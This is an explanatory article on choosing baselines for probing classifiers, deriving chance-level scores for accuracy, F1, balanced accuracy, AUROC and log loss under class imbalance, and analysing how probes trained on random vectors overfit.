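# Random Baselines for Probing Experiments: Majority-Class Predictions and Probes Trained on Random Vectors

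## Probing experiments and the problem of unequal classes

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a sentence or an image, into lists of numbers, or vectors, that it passes from layer to layer. Nobody can tell by looking at a vector what it records about the input. Probing is a common way to find out. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input (the tense of a sentence, say) from the vector alone, then checks its predictions on examples not used in training. Researchers usually call the vector given to the probe the *representation*.

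A probe can score well because the representation carries information about the property, or simply because most examples share one label and the probe has learned to predict it. Majority-class and random baselines measure how well a classifier can score from this imbalance alone.

### How a probing experiment runs

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether a network trained to translate English into French had also learned English grammar. One property they tested was voice, meaning whether a sentence is active or passive. They labelled 10,000 English sentences by applying rules to each sentence's parse tree, then ran the sentences through the translation network, keeping its weights frozen. For each sentence, they saved the vector of 1,000 numbers that summarises it in the network's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence.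 They trained a logistic regression on 9,000 of these vectors to predict the voice label, and it correctly classified 92.8% of the remaining 1,000.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest probes. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a learned constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. Because the bias does not depend on the input, it can encode which class is more common even when the vector contains nothing useful. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points in a network at once without influencing the network. Other researchers prefer a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small neural network, because the vector may encode a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

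The basic probing method has changed little in a decade. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits a logistic probe to a language model's vector for the last token of a sentence, usually the punctuation mark, to predict whether the sentence is grammatical. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) trains linear probes on data labelled with 28 classes. It uses a stratified split, with 70% of the examples for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and each class in the same proportion in all three parts. Stratifying is good practice, but it preserves any class imbalance, so the class proportions a probe learns in training also hold in the test set.

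Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, state the common view that if a tense classifier succeeds, the encoder is storing readable tense information in its vectors. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, reasoned that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful form. Neither inference shows that the network uses the property in its own task.

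Both inferences also need a baseline to compare accuracy against. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which can't be determined from the score alone. Adi and colleagues probed sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors. Accuracy reached at most 65% for sorting sentences into eight length bands and 70% for identifying which of two words came first. The length result is much stronger relative to its baseline, because always predicting the most common length band gives only 20.1% accuracy, while the word-order task has two equal classes and so has a baseline of 50%.

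Shi and colleagues also reported the majority-class baseline for their voice experiment. Active sentences made up 82.8% of the test set, so the probe's 92.8% accuracy on the translation network was ten points above the baseline. When they repeated the experiment on a network trained to reproduce its English input, the probe scored 82.7%. They called this no better than chance, though it would look respectable without the baseline.

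### Accuracy and its alternatives on a lopsided test set

Suppose a test set of 1,000 items in which 900 belong to one class and 100 to another. A classifier that ignores its input and always names the common class scores 90%. Now suppose a probe produces these predictions on the same items:

| | Probe predicts common | Probe predicts rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly common | 840 | 60 | 900 |
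| Truly rare | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A table like this, which counts every combination of true and predicted class, is called a confusion matrix. *Accuracy* is the share of all items that the probe labels correctly, here 840 plus 60 out of 1,000, or 90%. The probe therefore has the same accuracy as the classifier that ignores its input, even though it correctly labels 60 of the 100 rare items and that classifier labels none of them correctly. Imbalance can thus hide a real signal as well as make an uninformative probe look good. This is a reason for some caution about the 82.7% above, since accuracy at the majority level does not by itself prove that the vectors contain no information about voice.

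*Balanced accuracy* is the share of correct labels within each class, averaged over the classes. The probe gets 93.3% of the common items and 60% of the rare ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 76.7%. The constant classifier gets 100% and 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Opitz (2024) calls the same quantity macro recall in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* and proves that it equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every class were rescaled to the same size. Ordinary accuracy depends on the class shares of the particular test set.

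*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Recall is the share of the class's items that the probe finds, and precision is the share of its predictions of that class that are right. For the rare class, recall is 60% and precision is 50%, since only 60 of the 120 items the probe labels rare are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.545. The common class has an F1 of 0.944, so macro-F1 is 0.745, compared with 0.474 for the constant classifier.

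Opitz shows that macro-F1 treats all classes equally only loosely, though people often choose it for that reason. A class's precision depends on how many items of the other classes there are to mislabel. If the rare class grew from 100 items to 900 and the probe still found 60% of them, its balanced accuracy would not change, but its macro-F1 would rise from 0.745 to 0.76. Opitz also notes that another metric, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, is also called macro-F1, and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. For the table above, they are almost equal.

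*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the probe's scores before they are converted to labels. For two classes, it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose two rare items, treated as positive, score 0.8 and 0.3, and three common items score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The rare item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The curve plots the share of positives that the classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the cutoff changes. *LxCIM* (2025), a paper on ranking metrics, explains that these two shares are equal at every cutoff for a random classifier, so the area is 0.5.

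The AUROC baseline of 0.5 doesn't depend on the class proportions, which makes AUROC attractive for probing. But the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that the curve can mislead when classes are unequal. For example, the confusion matrix shows that the probe wrongly labelled 60 of the 900 common items as rare. That false positive rate of 6.7% looks small on the curve, but those 60 items are half of everything the probe labelled rare.

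The choice of metric matters more when the classes are more unequal. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) simulated a classifier that gives the right answer with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a label at random in proportion to the class frequencies. With two classes, accuracy became more distorted as either class became more common. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 were robust to this imbalance, although chance could still raise both scores.

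Recent probing work tends to report at least one of these alternatives. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots probe accuracy at every layer of a small language model against the majority-class baseline. It also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944 for the probe that separates the model's refusals from its wrong answers, as evidence that the probe is not just predicting "wrong" every time. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) probes for 78 properties, many of them rare molecular substructures. It discards training examples until the classes are equal in size, leaves the test set unbalanced, and reports macro-F1.

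### Three baselines

Changing the metric does not remove the need for a comparison, and three baselines supply one.

The *majority-class baseline* predicts the most common training class for every test item. *Random prediction* draws a label at random for each test item, either uniformly or in proportion to the class prior, which is the share of examples in each class. The *random-vector probe* is the same probe, trained and tested with the same labels but on random vectors instead of the representations.

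The two kinds of random prediction can differ widely in accuracy. In the 900-to-100 example, a uniform draw is right half the time and a proportional draw 82% of the time, so readers need to know which kind a paper means by "a random baseline". Unlike both, the random-vector probe is trained. It has to learn the class shares from the labels, as the real probe does, and may learn them imperfectly.

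Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, used both random prediction and random-vector probes as baselines. They point out that if the training set is imbalanced, a probe can learn the class distribution even when the representation holds no information about the property being probed. They describe random prediction as removing anything a classifier could have learned, including the class distribution, and the random-vector probe as a baseline with access only to the class distribution.

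Terminology differs between papers. Belinkov uses "random baselines" to mean probes on a randomised version of the network, usually one with the same architecture and untrained weights. The vectors from such a network still depend on the input, whereas Klubička and Kelleher's random vectors do not.

### Class frequencies and memorisation as separate questions

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers on word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, and both papers used a majority-class baseline. Köhn (2015), in *What’s in an Embedding?*, predicted grammatical features such as part of speech, case and gender in seven languages. He defined the majority baseline as the accuracy a classifier would reach without any information, and treated the gap between the probe's accuracy and this baseline as the embeddings' contribution. He also calculated an approximate ceiling by giving each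 word the class it most often had in the training data, since a probe that sees only a word's fixed vector must label that word the same way every time.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) encountered the problem of unequal classes in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, where they predicted facts about countries and cities recorded in a public knowledge base. Most of the facts were numbers, such as a country's fertility rate, but several hundred were yes-or-no attributes, many of which hold for only a few places. On the yes-or-no attributes of cities, a baseline that predicted the more common answer had an accuracy of 0.97, and the probe had an accuracy of 0.99. They called the baseline's predictions useless, because it always predicted that a city lacked the attribute, and they computed F-scores as a check. On countries, the baseline and the probe had accuracies of 0.86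 and 0.90, but F-scores of 0.13 and 0.51.

Conneau and colleagues built ten probing tasks for sentence vectors and aimed to give every class in a task the same number of examples. They still reported a majority-class baseline, which was useful because some classes remained unequal. That baseline is 20.0% on a task with six classes and 17.9% on one with eight, where equal classes would give 16.7% and 12.5%.

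Earlier comparisons mostly tested what class frequencies alone can yield, but a different worry became prominent in 2018. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that with plenty of labelled data, probes on an untrained network came within a few points of probes on a trained one in predicting parts of speech. Class frequencies cannot explain this result. Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that the untrained network's vectors still contain information about which words are nearby, and that a flexible probe can memorise which tags go with which words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked more generally whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has just learned the task. Their control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, measure how much a probe can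 memorise.

The second question is what a flexible probe can extract from input that is uninformative about the property, or that it can memorise. Memorisation and class imbalance can each raise accuracy without the other. On perfectly balanced data, a probe may score forty points above the majority-class baseline mostly by memorising words. A probe with almost no capacity to memorise may still score 90% if nine items in ten share a label. There are other possible explanations for high accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* warns that margins over the majority baseline overstate its evidence that the model's vectors encode correctness, and it also compares its probes with features of the prompt.

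Klubička and Kelleher give both concerns as reasons for their random baselines: that a probe may learn the class proportions, and that a powerful probe may be "detecting an empty signal". But a random-vector probe mainly addresses the first. If every example gets its own freshly drawn vector, a word that occurs in both the training and test data has unrelated vectors in each, so anything the probe memorised in training doesn't help it on the test set.

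## What predictions unrelated to the input score on each metric

A probe that has learned nothing from its input still gets a score. The *no-signal score* is a metric's average value when predictions are statistically independent of the labels. It depends on the metric, and often on the class proportions in the test set and how often the probe predicts each class. Most no-signal scores take only a line or two of algebra to derive, so readers can often calculate one for a published probe even when the paper reports no baseline. Scores from single runs vary around these averages, and they vary more when the test set is small.

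### Accuracy

Let $p_k$ be the share of test items that belong to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of predictions that name class $k$. If predictions are independent of labels, an item belongs to class $k$ and also receives the prediction $k$ with probability $p_k q_k$. Summing over the $K$ classes gives

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k q_k .$$

The $q_k$ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the class shares and cannot exceed the largest share. A predictor that ignores the input therefore cannot have an expected accuracy above the share of the most common test class. It reaches that limit only if it always predicts the most common class, or one of the most common classes if several tie.

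The three baselines differ only in $q_k$. A uniform draw has $q_k = 1/K$, which gives an accuracy of $1/K$ whatever the class shares are. A draw in proportion to the class shares has $q_k = p_k$, which gives $\sum p_k^2$. The majority-class baseline always predicts the most common class, which gives $\max p_k$. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) lists the same three predictors as possible reference points for adjusting a metric.

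Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, probed a dataset whose five classes hold 70.1, 23.1, 3.5, 2.7 and 0.5% of the items. A uniform draw is right 20% of the time and the majority-class baseline 70.1%. The prior-matched draw scores 0.701² + 0.231² + 0.035² + 0.027² + 0.005², or about 55%, and 49 of those 55 points come from the most common class. So "above chance" on this dataset could mean above 20%, above 55% or above 70%. A probe with 60% accuracy would beat both random draws but not the majority-class baseline.

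When training and test shares agree, the three scores always fall in the same order. The prior-matched score $\sum p_k^2$ equals the uniform score, $1/K$, plus the sum of the squared differences between each $p_k$ and $1/K$, so it is never below the uniform score. By the argument above, it is also never above the majority score. The three scores are equal when the classes are the same size.

### When training and test shares differ

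A baseline normally takes its class shares from the training labels, but the $p_k$ in the formula are the class shares in the test set. Suppose that in a two-class task, 90% of training items but only 10% of test items belong to class A. Always predicting A scores 10%, the prior-matched draw scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and the uniform draw still scores 50%. The ceiling is still the largest class share in the test set, which is now class B's 90%, but nobody could tell from the training labels that they should predict B.

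Smaller mismatches are common in practice. *Metrics and scoring*, in scikit-learn's user guide, gives an example using the iris dataset, which contains 150 flowers divided equally among three species. The example merges two of the species into one class, which then makes up 66.7% of the data. It splits the data at random without stratifying, and the majority-class baseline scores only 57.9% on the test set. A linear support vector machine scores 63%, which looks worse than a constant prediction when compared with the 66.7% share in the full dataset, but is slightly better than the constant prediction's score on the same test set.

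*Probing Chemical Language Models* balanced only the training set, which leaves the majority-class baseline undefined because no training class is the most common. A probe that ignores the input will have an accuracy of $1/K$ if it predicts each of the $K$ classes equally often. If it always predicts the same class, its accuracy will be that class's share of the test set, which may be large or tiny.

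### Balanced accuracy and kappa

If predictions ignore the labels, the probe names class $k$ equally often among items of every class, so its recall for class $k$ is $q_k$. Balanced accuracy averages the recalls:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k = \frac{1}{K} .$$

The class shares have dropped out, and so has the choice of baseline. Uniform draws, prior-matched draws and the majority class all score $1/K$.

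In Opitz's betting interpretation of this result, a bettor pays one coin for each prediction and, when it is right, collects the inverse of the true class's share of the data. Correctly guessing a class that makes up a tenth of the data returns ten coins. At these odds, every strategy that ignores the input breaks even on average, and the bettor profits only if the classifier's balanced accuracy exceeds $1/K$.

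Cohen's kappa takes a different route and subtracts the no-signal accuracy directly:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \sum p_k q_k}{1 - \sum p_k q_k} .$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of the probe's own predictions that fall in class $k$. The probe in the 900-to-100 example had the same 90% accuracy as the constant classifier. It predicted the common class for 880 items and the rare class for 120, so its no-signal accuracy is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or 80.4%. Its kappa is 0.096 divided by 0.196, or 0.49, while the constant classifier has a kappa of 0. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has the same numerator as kappa but a different denominator. Its no-signal score is also 0, although for a constant classifier the formula gives zero over zero.

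*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) calls this property a constant baseline and considers it perhaps the most important non-trivial property of a metric. Kappa and MCC have it, unlike accuracy and F1. However, Opitz shows that kappa and MCC can sometimes go up when a classifier makes an additional error, which never happens with balanced accuracy.

### F1 for one class and macro-F1

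For a single class with test share $p$, which the predictor names with frequency $q$, the no-signal recall is $q$ and the no-signal precision is $p$, since any random selection of items contains the class at its usual rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q} .$$

The F1 score for a class rises with $q$, the fraction of inputs predicted to be in that class. For a class with a 10% share, prior-matched draws score 0.10, uniform draws between two classes score 0.17, and predicting the class every time scores 0.18. The majority-class baseline never predicts this class and scores 0 by the usual convention, so it is the weakest possible comparison for F1 on a rare class.

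van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, turned this reasoning into a general baseline for two classes. Their classifier labels a random fraction of the test items positive. They derived its expected score on a long list of metrics, then chose whichever fraction gives the best score on each. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that, for any metric that does not depend on the order of the test items, no binary classifier that ignores its input has a better expected score when that order is random. It leaves the case of more than two classes open, though for accuracy the weighted-average argument above covers any number of classes.

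In a heart disease dataset used by van de Bijl and colleagues, 45.9% of patients have the disease. Always answering "healthy" gives the best input-blind accuracy, 54.1%, while always answering "diseased" gives the best input-blind F1, 0.629. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the patients' data both scored below 0.629. Van de Bijl and colleagues consider this a major warning sign, which seems a little strong here because the test set was a tenth of 303 patients and F1 favours predicting the disease too often. A classifier that diagnosed the disease at its true rate without using the data would score only 0.459, so one that diagnosed at that rate and scored 0.55 would have learned something from the data despite falling below the Dutch Draw baseline of 0.629. Comparing a probe with the no-signal score at its own prediction rate tests whether it has any signal, while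 comparing it with the best input-blind score tests whether a constant answer would have done better.

Macro-F1 averages the per-class F1 scores. Over-predicting one class no longer raises the score, because it means predicting other classes less often. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so each class's F1 is at most $(p_k+q_k)/2$, and these bounds average to $1/K$. Macro-F1 reaches $1/K$ only when $q_k = p_k$ for every class, as Opitz notes, so the best input-blind predictor draws labels at random in proportion to the class priors. The other metric called macro-F1 is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. On that metric, any input-blind predictor that predicts every class at least occasionally scores exactly $1/K$.

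*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how far below $1/K$ macro-F1 can fall. It tested whether language models can tell when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation and when it should stay silent, with speaking up correct about 13% of the time. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have been silent and had a macro-F1 of 0.096, while GPT-4o missed every moment when it should have spoken and scored 0.462. The formula gives about 0.1 for a random predictor that predicts "speak" 99% of the time and about 0.47 for one that never does. Nearly all of the gap between the two models therefore comes from how often they spoke, and neither score is evidence that the model could recognise the right moment.

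These results assume that each item has exactly one label. When an item can have several, each label is a separate yes-or-no decision, and macro-F1 usually averages only the "yes" scores. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that always answering "yes" is then optimal for a rare label when the classifier is uninformative. It gives expected scores of 0.67 and 0.18 for two such labels, which match the formula's values for labels that apply to half and a tenth of items.

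Micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts over classes before calculating F1, equals accuracy when each item has one label, so it has the same no-signal score. According to scikit-learn, this is true only if every class is included. Researchers sometimes leave out a catch-all class such as "none of these". If they left out the 70.1% class in the five-class dataset, always predicting that class would score 0 and always predicting the 23.1% class would score 0.36.

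The table gives expected scores on a large test set with the five class shares above. Weighted F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores, weighted by class share. The geometric mean of recalls is a variant of balanced accuracy that multiplies the recalls and takes the $K$th root, which penalises low recall on any class.

| Metric | Uniform draw | Prior-matched draw | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
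| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three baselines, the majority class is the hardest to beat on accuracy, the prior-matched draw on macro-F1, and the uniform draw on the geometric mean. A baseline chosen for one metric can therefore be far too easy to beat on another.

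### Metrics that use scores or probabilities

AUROC, average precision and log loss take a number for each item, so a baseline that ignores the input must output numbers. The simplest such baseline outputs the same probabilities for every item.

With two classes, scores that are independent of the labels have an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the class proportions. Such scores have the same distribution among positive and negative items, so in a random pair of one positive and one negative item, the positive is as likely to score lower as higher, and ties count half. A constant output ties every pair and scores exactly 0.5. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, explain that the proportions do not matter because AUROC for a class is an average, over its positive items, of the fraction of negative items with lower scores. Duplicating all the positives or all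 the negatives leaves that average unchanged.

Average precision adds up the precision at each cutoff in the ranked list, weighted by the recall gained there. If the ranking is random, precision at every cutoff is about $p$, the overall share of positives, so average precision is about $p$ too. For the same 900-to-100 test set, that is 0.1 if the rare class is positive and 0.9 if the common class is. Readers therefore can't interpret an average precision of 0.9 unless the paper says which class it treated as positive. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, describes making the rare class positive as the general approach, and notes that AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

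Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true class, so lower is better. If a baseline outputs the same probabilities $r_k$ for every item, its expected loss is $-\sum p_k \log r_k$. This is smallest when $r_k = p_k$, where it equals the entropy of the labels:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

Prati and Johari derive the two-class version from a general theorem about losses that a forecaster minimises by reporting true probabilities. Varying the output at random from item to item raises the expected loss because the logarithm is concave. For the five class shares above, always predicting the shares themselves gives a log loss equal to their entropy, which is 0.83 with natural logarithms, compared with 1.61 for predicting equal probabilities. A probe can therefore almost halve its log loss just by learning how common each class is.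 But a baseline that gives the most common class a probability of 1 has an infinite loss, since it is sometimes wrong.

A mismatch between class shares in the training and test sets can greatly increase cross-entropy loss. A baseline that predicts the 90-to-10 split of its training set has an expected loss of 1.20 on a 50-to-50 test set, against 0.69 for one that outputs equal probabilities.

The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, summed over classes. The best score possible without using the input is $1 - \sum p_k^2$, which is 1 minus the accuracy of drawing labels at random from the class prior. For the five classes, this is 0.45.

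### Pooled AUROC is an exception

With more than two classes, researchers usually compute an AUROC for each class against the rest, using the probe's probability for that class. Each of these AUROCs has a no-signal score of 0.5, so their average does too, whether it is unweighted (macro-averaged AUROC) or weighted by class share.

Micro-averaged AUROC instead puts the scores for all classes into one list and computes a single AUROC. Each item contributes $K$ entries, one for each class, and only the entry for its true class counts as positive. Scores for different classes are now ranked against each other, so class frequencies can affect the result.

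Take 100 items with class shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a baseline that outputs exactly these three numbers for every item. The list has 300 entries:

| Class | Score given to every item | Positive entries | Negative entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

A positive entry for A outscores the 170 negative entries for B and C and ties with the 30 for A. If ties count as half, it wins 185 of 200 comparisons, or 0.925. A positive entry for B wins 0.65 of its comparisons, and one for C wins 0.225. Weighting these by the share of positive entries in each class gives 0.7 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.80.

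A baseline that gives every item identical output has a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.80, which many readers would take as a sign of a good classifier. For the five-class dataset it would be 0.90. Only the order of the outputs matters, so the baseline has to rank the classes correctly from most common to rarest, but it doesn't need their exact shares. If it outputs equal probabilities for all classes, every comparison is a tie and the score falls to 0.5.

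The common advice to use micro-averaging when classes are imbalanced is therefore risky. scikit-learn's worked example, *Multiclass Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC)*, calls micro-averaging preferable to macro-averaging when classes are highly imbalanced. *Optimizing In Vivo Oral Lesion Classification from Electrical Impedance Spectroscopy* (2026), which classifies mouth tissue from electrical measurements, reports micro-averaged AUROC on its multiclass tasks because it "takes into account class imbalances". Micro-averaging does this in the sense that common classes supply more of the positive entries, but a predictor can therefore raise its score by favoring common classes, which makes 0.5 the wrong reference point. Prati and Johari likewise find that class shares affect micro-averaged AUROC but not the AUROC for a single class.

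In a MathWorks forum question, *AUC for multiclass classification*, a user reported a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.76 and a macro-averaged AUROC of 0.55 for a classifier on three classes of 185, 199 and 720 items, and asked which to use. Using the class proportions as the predicted scores for every item would give a micro-averaged AUROC of about 0.74. Most of the classifier's apparent success could therefore come from class frequencies, and the macro-averaged score is probably the better guide to what it learned.

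### Which metrics reward knowing the class shares

The no-signal score for average precision is higher for more common classes, but a predictor that ignores the input cannot raise it by learning the class shares. F1 for a single class is similar, because the best strategy without the input is to predict that class every time, however common it is.

Knowing the class shares improves accuracy, weighted F1, log loss, the Brier score and micro-averaged AUROC. It also improves macro-F1, but only up to $1/K$. It does not improve balanced accuracy, kappa, MCC, or per-class or macro-averaged AUROC. Mendi and Bent saw this difference in a model they fine-tuned. When the training data contained more cases for speaking up than the test data did, the model learned the wrong rate of speaking, so macro-F1 fell while AUROC stayed essentially the same.

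Without running a baseline, a researcher knows the no-signal score for balanced accuracy ($1/K$), kappa and MCC (0), and per-class or macro-averaged AUROC (0.5). Calculating it for accuracy, per-class F1, average precision, log loss and micro-averaged AUROC requires each class's share of the test set. Accuracy and F1 also require each class's share of the probe's predictions.

Researchers who prefer to run a baseline can use a ready-made one. scikit-learn's *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier* documents a classifier that ignores its input and takes its class shares from the training labels. It has five settings:

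- `most_frequent` always predicts the commonest training class, with a probability of 1.
- `prior`, the default, predicts the same labels but outputs the training class shares as its probabilities.
- `stratified` draws each label at random in proportion to the training shares.
- `uniform` draws each label at random with equal probability.
- `constant` always predicts a class that the user names.

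`most_frequent` and `prior` have identical accuracy and F1, but the log loss of `most_frequent` is infinite in principle, while that of `prior` equals the label entropy if the class shares match in the training and test sets. Only `prior` is therefore a sensible baseline for log loss. The problem with micro-averaged AUROC also shows up with `prior`. For F1 on a rare class, `constant` set to that class is the strongest of these baselines, and F1 with a minority positive class is a major reason given in scikit-learn's user guide for including it. For balanced accuracy, the scoring function has an `adjusted` option that rescales the no-signal score to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1.

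## What a probe learns from random vectors

How well a random-vector probe learns the class proportions depends on the number of examples, the number of dimensions and the training settings. A probe with plenty of examples predicts the most common class almost every time, but one with too few fits chance patterns in the training set and scores below the majority-class baseline, sometimes barely better than random guessing.

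### Intercept and weights

Every training label helps to estimate the intercept (or bias) in a linear probe's score, so the intercept soon favours the common class. Each weight depends on the correlation between one coordinate and the labels. For random vectors the true correlation is zero, but in a sample of $n$ examples it is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, positive or negative.

With 10,000 examples that is only 0.01, so no single coordinate matters much. But a probe on 768-dimensional vectors can combine 768 of these accidental correlations to reduce its training error. On new vectors they only add noise to the score, with a variance that grows with $d/n$, the number of dimensions per training example. The probe predicts the rare class whenever this noise outweighs the intercept.

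### The expected accuracy under least squares

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a probe trained by least squares. Let the common class have label +1 and share $p$, and let the other class have label −1. The labels then have mean $2p-1$ and variance $1-(2p-1)^2$. Let each vector have $d$ independent normal coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The probe has an intercept and predicts the common class when its score is above zero.

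Because the vectors are unrelated to the labels, the best possible probe has an intercept of $2p-1$ and weights of zero. The fitted weights average zero too, but they vary from one training set to the next. If $X$ is the matrix of training vectors, their covariance is the label variance times $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, and for normal coordinates this inverse averages the identity matrix divided by $n-d-1$. The score of a new random vector is therefore roughly normal, with mean $2p-1$ and variance

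$$s^2 = \left(1-(2p-1)^2\right)\frac{d}{n-d-1} .$$

(Estimating the intercept changes the 1 in the denominator to a 2 and adds a variance of order $1/n$. Both are negligible here.) The probe predicts the common class with probability $q = \Phi\left((2p-1)/s\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since its predictions are independent of the test labels, the no-signal formula for accuracy applies and simplifies to

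$$\text{expected accuracy} = 1 - p + (2p-1)\,q .$$

As an illustration, take 3,561 training examples and a common class with a 70% share. These figures are calculations, not experimental results:

| Dimensions | Common class predicted | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 99.8% | 70% | 69.9% |
| 768 | 79.7% | 76% | 61.9% |
| 3,000 | 57.5% | 99% | 53.0% |

The training accuracies come from a similar approximation. The fitted score of a training example includes, on average, a share $d/n$ of the example's own label, which moves the score towards the correct label. Test accuracy falls as training accuracy rises, and it approaches 50% as $d$ approaches $n$. At about 1,460 dimensions, test accuracy is down to 58%, the same as guessing labels at random in proportion to the class shares. Balanced accuracy stays at 50% throughout.

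With 768 dimensions, a probe trained on random vectors would need about 21,000 examples, or 27 per dimension, to come within half a point of the majority-class baseline. How far the probe falls below the baseline also depends on the class shares. With 3,561 examples, 768 dimensions and a 90% majority class, the expected accuracy is 89.6%, only 0.4 points below the baseline, because a larger majority makes the intercept larger relative to the noise.

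### How this compares with published theory

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for the prediction error of least squares on normal inputs. When $d$ is at most $n-2$, fitting the weights adds, on average, the noise variance times $d/(n-d-1)$ to the squared error, the same factor as above. They credit this part of the result to Breiman and Freedman. They assume normal noise, whereas labels take only two values, but the average error depends on the noise only through its variance. They also prove that the error in a single run is close to this average when $n$ and $d$ are large.

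This result does not require normally distributed vectors. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) assumes independent coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. For large samples, it gives the factor as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma = d/n$. At 768 dimensions and 3,561 examples, this and the exact formula both give 0.275.

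The same large-sample result holds when the coordinates are correlated, as they are in real representations. An unregularised least-squares probe on real 768-dimensional vectors should therefore lose about as much to overfitting as one on random vectors. If it scored 65% in the example above, it would be below the majority-class baseline but three points above the random-vector probe. With a large enough test set, that three-point gap would be evidence of a signal in the representations.

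Past $d = n$, many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Adding dimensions now helps because the probe can spread the fit over more, smaller weights. Belkin and colleagues' factor becomes $n/(d-n-1)$. With the intercept fitted separately, the expected accuracy in the example recovers to 54.5% at 5,120 dimensions and 63.0% at 20,000.

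This second fall in error is called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces similar curves to much earlier work on linear classifiers, including curves Duin plotted for real data. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) calls the theorem for normal inputs well known, and notes that such inputs amount to white noise and often have little practical use. A random-vector baseline, however, needs white noise.

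### Perfect training accuracy without a signal

Most linear probes use logistic regression instead of least squares. The mechanism is the same, but the exact accuracies differ. Logistic regression also has a threshold above which it can label every training example correctly, even when the labels are random.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied when a flat boundary can separate randomly labelled points. Call a labelling separable if some linear classifier gets every point right. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the counting formula by adding points one at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, so that labelling yields two separable labellings. Otherwise it yields one. Repeating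 this count for $n$ points in general position and a classifier with $k$ weights gives the share of all labellings that are separable:

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n-1}{i} .$$

This share is also the probability of getting fewer than $k$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. A classifier with two weights and an intercept has $k = 3$, so for four points in a plane the share is 7/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. At $n = 2k$ the share is exactly one half, which is why Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight.

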